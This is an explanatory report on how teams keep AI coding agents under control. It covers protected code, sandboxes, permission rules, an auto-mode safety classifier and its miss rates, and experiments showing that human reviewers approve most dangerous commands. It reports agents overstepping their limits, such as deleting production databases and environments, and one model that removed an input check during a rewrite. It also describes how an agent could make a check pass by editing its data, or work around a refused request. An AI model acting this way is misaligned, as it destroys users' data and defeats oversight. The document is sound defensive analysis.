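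| Product recommendations | Poor suggestions | Yes, at once | Very little | Few | No |

The recommendation code stays open to agents despite its poor tests because a mistake there does little harm. Good test coverage is weak evidence that code is safe to open, since the currency mistake passed all of the shop's tests.

In a large program, nobody remembers where all the critical code is. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for security checks automatically. It looks for functions whose names suggest a check, such as those that begin with "validate" or "auth". Since names aren't always that clear, it also starts from dangerous operations, such as running a database query, and works back to where a user's input enters the program. Any function along the way that can reject the input is a candidate for protection. The shop could find its checks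 on payments the same way, by starting from the line that charges a card.

Most tools can close files and folders to agents, but not single functions. If a shop's price calculation shares a file with the code that displays prices, the shop has to close both or neither. It helps if a person first moves the critical functions into their own folder.

The list of closed code should stay short. If the shop closed half its code, its developers would have to opt in so often that they would soon do it without thinking. AWS warns that teams work around checks that cause too much friction, and suggests that a failed check should block a change to the main branch but only produce a warning on other branches.

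### Edits elsewhere that change protected behaviour

Closing a folder to agents protects its code from edits, but changes elsewhere may still alter how that code behaves. Suppose the closed folder holds the price calculation, which reads the number of decimal places from a shared settings file outside the folder. An agent tidying up a sales report changes that setting from 2 to 0, and every customer's total is rounded to whole dollars. Or the agent upgrades a library for an unrelated task, and the new version rounds half-cents differently. The agent that crashed a live program on Cloudflare made the same kind of mistake when it added an incompatible library.

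The shop can add to its closed list the settings and library versions that its critical code relies on. Closing a settings file that every feature uses would be impractical, so the shop should first move the pricing settings into a separate file.

A check on behaviour covers dependencies that nobody thought of. Before each merge, the pipeline could recalculate 10,000 past orders and stop if any total had changed, whichever files the agent had edited. This check would also catch the currency mistake. The recorded orders and the check belong on the closed list, because an agent could otherwise make the check pass by editing them.

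GitHub tells developers to be especially alert to changes in workflow files, which define the pipeline steps that all the other files go through, including the tests meant to catch mistakes.

### Layers of enforcement

Writing the list into the agent's standing instructions is the weakest way to enforce it. Anthropic notes that these instructions do not change what Claude Code allows. They are still useful, because an agent told that a folder is off limits can plan around it instead of being refused halfway through a task. For bug fixes, AWS recommends giving the agent a written list of behaviours that must keep working, which a reviewer can later compare with the finished change.

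Rules in the harness are firmer. Claude Code's rules, much like those in Codex, can allow an action, deny it or require a person's approval. According to Anthropic, deny rules apply in every permission mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. However, a rule that matches the text of a command misses other commands with the same effect.

A sandbox avoids that problem because the operating system enforces it on every program the agent starts, however the agent phrases the command. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, a beta feature of Codex that sets access for each folder. The shop could write:

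```
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"pricing" = "read"
"payments" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

With this profile, the agent can edit most of the project. It can read but not change the pricing and payment folders, and it cannot read or change the ".env" files, which usually hold passwords.

A team should test such a rule before relying on it. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, reports that in April 2026 the agent could read almost anything on a computer regardless of configuration, although the documentation described a way to prevent this. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the sandbox in a later version fails closed on Linux and Windows, blocking access to denied paths. Codex includes a command that runs any program inside its sandbox,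 so the shop can check in a minute whether a sandboxed program can change a pricing file.

The remaining layers are on the site that hosts the team's shared code, and they check the finished change instead of the agent's commands. On GitHub and similar sites, a team can name an owner for certain files and require that person's approval before anyone merges a change to them, regardless of which agent, tool or command produced it. The list of owners is also a file in the project, so it needs an owner too.

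Requiring an owner's approval only works if every change goes through a merge. A protected branch blocks changes made any other way. But some changes, such as those to a live database, bypass the shared code, so the shop also has to withhold the database password from the agent or give it a read-only one.

### What agents close by default

The documentation of three widely used agents shows which settings apply if a team writes no rules of its own. The dates in the table matter because these settings change often. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described a Codex policy called "untrusted" in June 2026, but Vaughan reports that OpenAI had retired the policy by the end of August. The table includes two GitHub agents. One works on GitHub's own machines, and the other, covered by GitHub's *Application card*, runs in a developer's terminal.

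| Agent | Closed or restricted by default | Open by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode (November 2026) | A second model must approve edits to repository data, the agent's own settings, and files that configure the terminal, packages and builds | All other files in the project, and pushes to the main branch |
| Codex (June 2026) | The agent must ask before editing files outside the project or using the network, and the folders for version history and its own settings are read-only | All other files in the project |
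| Copilot cloud agent (April 2026) | The agent can push to only one branch, and cannot approve or merge its own work | Files on that branch |
| Copilot in the terminal (July 2026) | The agent must ask before every edit and command | None |

These defaults treat a company's payment code the same as its help pages, because the makers of an agent cannot know which folder holds a customer's payment code. The defaults mostly protect supporting files, such as build files and the agent's settings. A change to a build file can run a program later, when nobody is watching, and a change to the settings can remove the agent's other limits.

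By default, Claude Code's second model also blocks production deployments, changes to live feature flags, and edits that disable a security test. An agent in the shop could write a faster price calculation but could not switch it on for customers. GitHub follows a similar principle for its own agents, which cannot start an irreversible change without a person.

As the table shows, Claude Code is allowed to push to the main branch. Anthropic recommends an "ask" rule for teams that want a person to approve pushes, but notes that the agent can write the push command in ways the rule does not match. If the hosting site protects the branch, it will reject the push however the command is written. Without that protection, an agent's change could reach the shared code before anyone has looked at it.

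By default, Codex recommends letting the agent edit a folder if it has version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file and so makes mistakes easier for the team to undo. Otherwise, it recommends read-only access.

### Guidance compared with a gate

Chen and colleagues measured how much enforcement helps beyond instructions alone. They had language models revise 24 programs ten times in a row, for example to add features or make the code faster. Each program was 25 to 392 lines long and started with working security checks. They counted a series of revisions as degraded if a security scanner found more serious vulnerabilities at the end than at the start.

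| Protection | Degraded series | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 100% |
| A list of elements to preserve, as guidance only | 2.5% | 100% |
| A mandatory gate, without the list | 0% | 72% |
| The gate, the list, and lessons from rejected attempts | 0% | 77% |

The gate rejected any revision that failed the program's tests, introduced a serious vulnerability the scanner could detect, or changed too many lines. When it had the list, it also verified that the protected functions and checks were still there.

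Guidance worked better here than might be expected, given how weak written instructions are, apparently because it was specific. In a separate comparison, general security advice in the request reduced degradation only from 11.5% to 9.4%. A team that has only an instruction file should use it to name the exact functions that agents should leave alone.

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the gate and the measurement used the same scanner, so the gate blocked any revision that would have counted as degradation. Chen and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, look for damage that the scanner could not detect, such as a missing check on users' input. By that measure, 12.5% of the series got worse with no gate, 20.8% with a gate that used only the scanner, and 22.9% with one that used only the tests. With the full system, which also checked the list, 2.1% got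 worse.

In one case, a request to simplify the code led a model to delete the function that checked users' input. The scanner found nothing wrong because the remaining code matched none of its vulnerability patterns. Chen and colleagues suspect that models treat a clean scan as proof of safety and so attempt larger rewrites. The figures for hidden damage depend on one model's judgement, but they are consistent with the idea that a gate protects only what it checks. The shop's existing tests would miss the currency mistake, but blocking every edit to the pricing folder would prevent it.

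The drawback was that more than a fifth of the tasks remained unfinished even with the full system. Explaining each rejection to the model raised completion from 66% to 77% when the gate and the list were both in use. The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may find an acceptable revision more often. But a developer may have wanted some of the refused changes, so a gate needs a way to let those through.

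### A filesystem that asks when it needs to

YoloFS, the filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, handles this by letting the agent work freely on provisional copies and asking the user only about certain files. A session goes as follows:

1. The agent runs a command without asking. YoloFS sits between the command and the disk, and stores every change separately. The original files stay as they were, but the agent sees the project as if the changes were real.
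2. If the command tries to use a file that requires permission, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. The user can allow or refuse this one access, or save the answer as a rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses.
3. When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes so that the user can inspect them.
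5. At the end, the user sees the overall result, along with any access that YoloFS blocked, and either commits the changes to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit changes or alter the rules.

YoloFS has to ask before an agent opens sensitive files, because snapshots can reverse a deletion but cannot undo the exposure of a password the agent has read.

Each rule applies to a folder and everything in it, unless a more specific rule overrides it. The shop could allow edits throughout the project but set the pricing folder to "write-ask", so the agent could read the price calculation at any time but would need permission to change it. The developer would then opt in when the task required it, without having to predict which files the agent would need.

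Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. Some commands ran a short script that the agent could have read first, and others ran a compiled program. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the other.

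With YoloFS, the same agent noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 tasks, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. In one task, it saw that a code style checker had deleted two files, decided this was unusual, and restored the previous snapshot.

In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. For example, one deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent thought this was normal. YoloFS still held these changes for the user, so the real files were safe at that point. But the experiment did not test whether a person would have spotted the problem, and someone who also thought the deletion was normal might have committed it.

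The second test measured interruptions on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. YoloFS interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. The success rate was about the same, at 99% with YoloFS and 98% without. Codex also averaged 0.4 interruptions and completed every task. Claude Code would probably interrupt less today, because the test used a version released before auto mode became the default.

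The projects in the destructive tasks had at most 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to see. In a large project, one command can legitimately change hundreds of files, and a harmful change could be hard to spot among them. YoloFS also works only on Linux and covers only files. It would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database with a network request.

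### Designing the opt-in

An opt-in should grant only the access a task needs to continue. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, when the Codex sandbox blocked a command, Codex asked the user whether to run the whole command outside the sandbox. Agreeing gave the command access to everything the sandbox had protected, though it may have needed only one file. YoloFS instead asks the user about access to the specific file.

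In Claude Code's auto mode, a user who approves a blocked action in conversation must be similarly specific. According to Anthropic, telling the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, but telling it to "force-push this branch" does.

Changing the reviewer should not widen an opt-in either. Codex can send approval requests to a second model instead of a person, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The second model decides on the same requests a person would have received, and the protected folders stay protected.

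The opt-in also has to end. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* distinguishes approving an action once from approving that type of action. In Claude Code, an approval given in conversation normally covers one action, and some approvals for editing the agent's settings last for the session. Codex profiles and saved YoloFS rules remain in effect until somebody changes them. For most work on critical code, the natural length is a single task, because the agent may have to edit a file several times, and a permanent rule would still apply after the reason for it is gone.

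A restriction given in conversation can be lost when the harness shortens a long session. If a developer tells Claude Code not to push, auto mode blocks pushes only while that message remains in the conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

Someone who knows what the critical code has to do should decide whether to open it, and that person may not be the developer who wants the change. Companies that use Codex can restrict their developers to a list of approved profiles, and Codex then rejects any other profile, including those added in future versions.

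In Claude Code, files inside a project cannot loosen the second model's rules, because otherwise anyone who could edit the project, including an agent, could grant permissions. A developer's personal settings can, however, make exceptions to some of the company's blocks. Anthropic says that this combination of company and personal settings is "not a hard policy boundary". The only block that a developer cannot override is a deny rule in the settings that the company manages.

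In the shop, the developer who wants a faster checkout would ask the owner of the pricing code for access. The owner could open only the file that contains the calculation, for this task and on this branch, and close it again after the merge. The owner could attach conditions, such as keeping the old calculation behind a flag and recalculating the 10,000 past orders. The opt-in involves the person most likely to know about mixed orders before the agent starts, though it does not correct the agent's wrong assumption about currencies. The conditions help if the owner has forgotten about mixed orders.

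### How opt-ins accumulate

Many developers have given their agents standing permissions far broader than any one task needs. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of people who actively used Claude Code in a terminal had written at least one rule allowing shell commands to run without a prompt. The share was rising by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules allowed almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% of users let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% let it run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. About 48% of all active users had a rule this broad in the first case, and about 24% in the second.

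Rules are only part of the protection, because users can turn off permission prompts or choose "don't ask again" for a shell command. About 62% of users had done at least one of these at some time, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, but they are counts of settings and clicks, so they leave less room for interpretation than survey answers would.

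Permissions tend to accumulate because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, people notice a missing permission but not an unnecessary one. If a developer adds one permission a week and never deletes any, the agent has 52 after a year, most of them for tasks that ended long ago.

Permissions granted earlier can also let an agent change code that nobody meant to open to it. If a developer lets the agent run any Python program to avoid approving every test, the agent can also run one that rewrites the price calculation. A sandbox that keeps the pricing folder read-only still prevents this, because it restricts what running programs can do.

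In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest permission rules and sends the commands they cover to the second model, but the rules apply again as soon as the developer switches to another mode. The setup command also offers to delete them. A team could also give every standing permission an expiry date, much as Kubernetes developers note the release in which a flag should be removed. A developer who still needed the permission would notice the same day that it had expired and could renew it.

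## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for permission?

The owner of the shop's pricing code decides once, before the work starts, whether an agent may change the price calculation. With action approval, a person must decide much more often, and this protects the shop only if they notice the rare harmful request. The largest experiment so far suggests that people usually miss such requests.

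### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

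The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier, the second model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that the classifier allowed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
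| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than with the classifier alone.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests. Some of the drop may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. But fatigue cannot be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands.

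The company was testing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also would not have been harmed by a mistake. A developer whose agent is connected to the company's live database has more reason to read a prompt, and knows which folders and servers matter. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual. A real team may catch more or less than the testers' 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even four times that rate would be far below the classifier's.

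### Permission prompts and plans in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully they read, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

In plan mode, the agent reads the project and writes a plan for the user to approve, and it normally cannot edit the code until they do. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Developers probably reject many of these plans because they want a different approach, not because the plans are dangerous. But they have to read at least some of a plan to object to its approach.

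A plan also puts assumptions in a form that people can judge. The shop's agent might write that it will "look up the currency once per order", and a developer who knows about mixed orders could object before the agent writes any code. The same assumption would be harder to spot in a request to edit the file, where it would be a few changed lines among many.

But a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. The PocketOS agent deleted the database after it ran into a credential problem partway through a routine task, so a plan written at the start would not have mentioned the deletion. People can also approve plans carelessly. In the Claude Code terminal, Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but when a plan is waiting for a decision, it approves the plan.

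Anthropic also used its severity scale to compare manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent took an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that did harm on the scale of deleting production data. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because flagged sessions are not typical.

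### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced an early version of the feature, calls the old practice of asking about every edit and command a safe default, but notes that developers couldn't start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, an action now goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any written "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules.
2. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit ordinary files in the project without a review.
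3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most terminal commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.

The shop's currency mistake would pass at step 2. The classifier never examines an ordinary edit to the price calculation, because the team can review it later and undo it through version control. Auto mode replaces a person's approval of commands, but the team still has to find mistakes in the code.

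Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original classifier, which had two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second reasoned through the case before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

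The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The designers left out the explanations because an agent that mistakes a database for a test copy would repeat the error in its explanation, which might lead the classifier to make the same mistake. Leaving out the results makes it harder for hostile text in a file or web page to mislead the classifier. But the classifier then can't check where the agent got its information. For example, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

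By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It also blocks a forced deletion if it can't determine which folder the command would delete. The user can lift many of these blocks by specifically approving the action.

Some actions, which Anthropic calls "hard denies", stay blocked even if the user asks for them. They cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a company can add its own. A developer who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

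If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an unattended run, the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work.

Claude Code has a separate safeguard for deleting critical folders, such as the user's home directory. It asks the user in the terminal and refuses the deletion if nobody responds within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it immediately refuses any further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

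Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, including those in the VS Code editor, but organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode. Unattended runs also start in manual mode, and in these Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

### What the classifier misses

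In the experiment with testers, the classifier let through 116, or 11%, of the clearly dangerous commands. It also missed about nine, or 17%, of a harder set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. That test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default classifier is now Sonnet 5.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the project it was protecting.

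In most of the real cases the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to a force push. The designers tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

Outside researchers have also begun to test auto mode. The AmPermBench stress test used deliberately ambiguous requests and found that automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares auto mode with other approval systems for coding agents, but it uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so it tests auto mode's design more than the product customers use.

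Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. It makes sense only if someone who gets two important requests a day reads them much more carefully than someone who gets 50 routine ones. A team can reduce the number of requests by writing "ask" rules for only its few most serious commands and leaving the rest to the classifier, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

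### What developers say they check

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How carefully developers review finished code is therefore a poor predictor of how they handle permission prompts.

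The share of the developers who often approved requests without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be sensible, but developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

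Wu and colleagues found that 70% of people who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This could be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. The survey cannot show that inspecting diffs causes this, since careful developers may both inspect diffs and scrutinize sensitive actions.

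In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 others, about how they decide whether to grant an agent permission. Five considerations came up repeatedly: how much the action could affect, how risky it was, whether it fitted the task, how familiar the agent was, and where the agent was running. Almost everyone (98%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 82% were more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment. But 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56% would never give it full control of the machine.

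These rules are sensible, but applying them takes attention. About 48% of those surveyed said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

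Both surveys rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and people may overstate how careful they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. The testers in the experiment were different people, but their results suggest that people who believe they check such requests may still miss a dangerous one.

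### Does asking less often help?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three approval schemes with 113 participants who worked outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of everyday tasks, such as email and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

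| Scheme | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model approves some actions and sends the rest to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | about 40% |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the person for approval, so the first two groups faced the same seven decisions. The group with fewer prompts blocked slightly fewer of these actions, though the difference may be due to chance. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably more careful, but 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

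The people who set their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

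Yan concludes that "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be inclined to say yes, so it is not a neutral compromise between allowing and forbidding. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked both unrequested actions without stopping any necessary work, but only 10 of the 35 people in this group chose it. The participants didn't know in advance what the agent would ask for, so keeping the choice open was understandable.

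In theory, asking about everything could make an agent more dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability at request n = max(20%, 100% − 2% × max(0, n − 25))

The reviewer catches 50% of dangerous actions at the 50th request, which is 25 past the limit, and only 20% by the 65th.

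Suppose an agent in the shop takes 100 actions a day, and a dangerous one is equally likely to come at any point. If the agent asks about all 100, the reviewer catches about 56% of the dangerous actions on average and misses the other 44%. Now suppose an automatic filter approves 70 actions and sends the 30 that look riskiest to the reviewer, who catches 99% of the dangerous ones among them. If the filter wrongly approves 10% of dangerous actions, then 10% + (90% × 1%), or about 11%, get through in total.

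If the filter wrongly approved 60% of dangerous actions, more of them would get through than if the agent asked about every action. In this example, the filter helps only if it wrongly approves less than about 44% of them.

Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately difficult actions. With a reviewer who started to tire after 25 requests, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy was to ask about 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

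This was a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way, and the advantage of asking less follows from that assumption. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, and the testers were far from perfect. The last column below repeats the shop example with a reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as the testers did.

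| Policy | Requests a day | Danger that gets through, Turan's reviewer | Danger that gets through, reviewer like the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 100 | 44% | 89% |
| Filter that misses 10% of dangerous actions | 30 | 11% | 85% |
| Filter that misses 60% of dangerous actions | 30 | 60% | 93% |

A good filter removes most of the danger when the reviewer is like Turan's, but it barely helps when the reviewer is like the testers, who would approve most of the dangerous actions it passes to them. Asking less often is worthwhile only if people also get better at judging the remaining requests.

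### What a request should show

Most approval prompts give people little information to judge an action by. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that the typical prompt in commercial products shows a raw command on a single line, the least informative format they describe. More informative formats, such as a diff or a plan, usually accompany file edits and whole tasks.

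*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much extra information helps. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent doing office work. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user had said to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor "report.csv", which sounds harmless, but the agent had built that file from the raw invoices.

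The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 20, each with a more informative prompt than the last:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
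| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the effect may have helped further, but with groups this small, that extra gain could be chance. Stating the effect made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps: people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each of the two most informative prompts. Every other request the volunteers saw was forbidden, which probably kept them alert. In ordinary work, where almost every request is harmless, people might skip the extra text.

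The better prompts took about twice as long to read, so they are practical only if a team gets few of them. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, while five would take less than three. An automatic filter is useful partly because it leaves people time to read these prompts.

The accident with Prisma, in which an agent reset a website's live database while trying to compare two versions of its structure, shows what a raw command can hide. A prompt with only the command might not have prevented it, because the command appeared to be a comparison. A better prompt might have looked like this:

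```
Command:      compare database versions (Prisma)
Effect:       empties and rebuilds all 22 tables in the LIVE database
Can undo:     only from a backup; newest is 9 hours old
You asked:    "compare the two versions"
```

The command in the first line sounds routine, but the next two lines would give most people a reason to stop, even if they don't know what a shadow database is.

Something other than the agent must produce the "effect" line, because the agent judged the command harmless. YoloFS can list the files that a command changes because it first applies the changes provisionally. A harness could do the same for a database by running the command on a copy. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that recorded the agent's actions and used the record to work out their effect. It detected 89% of 120 test violations. The researchers recommend linking each statement in a summary to its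 evidence and showing clearly where evidence is missing, because a confident but wrong summary could make people less careful.

The "can undo" line follows advice from Salerno and colleagues, who found that people weigh what could go wrong and whether they could reverse it. They suggest explaining in the prompt how to undo the action, and requiring a stronger warning or a second confirmation for irreversible actions. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above compared prompts with and without that information.

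Reversibility can also determine what happens if nobody answers. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. Claude Code also uses a countdown before deleting a critical folder, but it refuses the deletion if nobody answers, which is the right outcome when the damage may be permanent.

A permission prompt should also make clear what a refusal covers. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Refusing to let an agent read a password file might mean "don't open this file" or "don't do anything that needs this password". The researchers recommend letting people choose which they mean, because an agent given only the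 narrower refusal may look for the password somewhere else.

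## Who should approve the finished change before it reaches users?

In auto mode, Claude Code edits ordinary files without asking for approval, so the shop's agent can finish the new price calculation before a person has looked at it. Someone then has to decide whether the shop should use it. That involves three decisions, though many teams make them all with a single click.

### Merging, deploying and releasing

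A merge adds the change to the shared code, deployment installs it, and release exposes customers to it. Each decision needs different knowledge:

| Decision | Who can make it | What that person needs to see | A reason to refuse in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Someone who knows the code and did not request the change | The changed lines, the agent's assumptions and the tests | An order can contain two currencies |
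| Deployment | An engineer who keeps the live system running | Other changes going out at the same time, database changes, and how to reinstall the old version | It is the busiest shopping day of the year |
| Release | The person who answers for orders and refunds | A comparison of old and new totals, the share of customers exposed, and the limit that will stop the release | The totals differ for 2% of orders |

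In many pipelines, a merge automatically starts a deployment, and if the new code has no feature flag, it reaches every customer at once. A reviewer who approves the merge is then also releasing the code, even if they meant only that it looked sensible.

In a small company, one person may have to make all three decisions. Making them at different times still helps, because some of the evidence isn't available at first. The shop cannot compare old and new totals on live orders until it has deployed the new calculation with its flag off.

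### Amazon's outages

Two disputed episodes at Amazon show why it matters which decision a new approval rule covers. In December 2025, customers lost access to Cost Explorer, an AWS service for tracking spending. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that the service was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that there had been two such outages, both small but "entirely foreseeable", according to the technology site The Stack.

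Amazon blames user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and denies that the second outage happened. The two accounts of the first outage are compatible, since an agent can delete an environment only if somebody has given it permission.

Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems. If the Financial Times's account is right, the agent acted directly on a live system, so code review would not have helped. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

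The second episode involved Amazon's retail website. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, customers saw wrong delivery times during an outage on 2 March 2026, and Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders. It reportedly lost 6.3 million more orders in another outage on 5 March. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the 5 March outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon attributed it at the time to "a software code deployment".

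The Financial Times then reported on an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the document, and that the later one no longer mentioned AI. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) cites the newspaper's report that a new rule would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

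Amazon says the report of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools is false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

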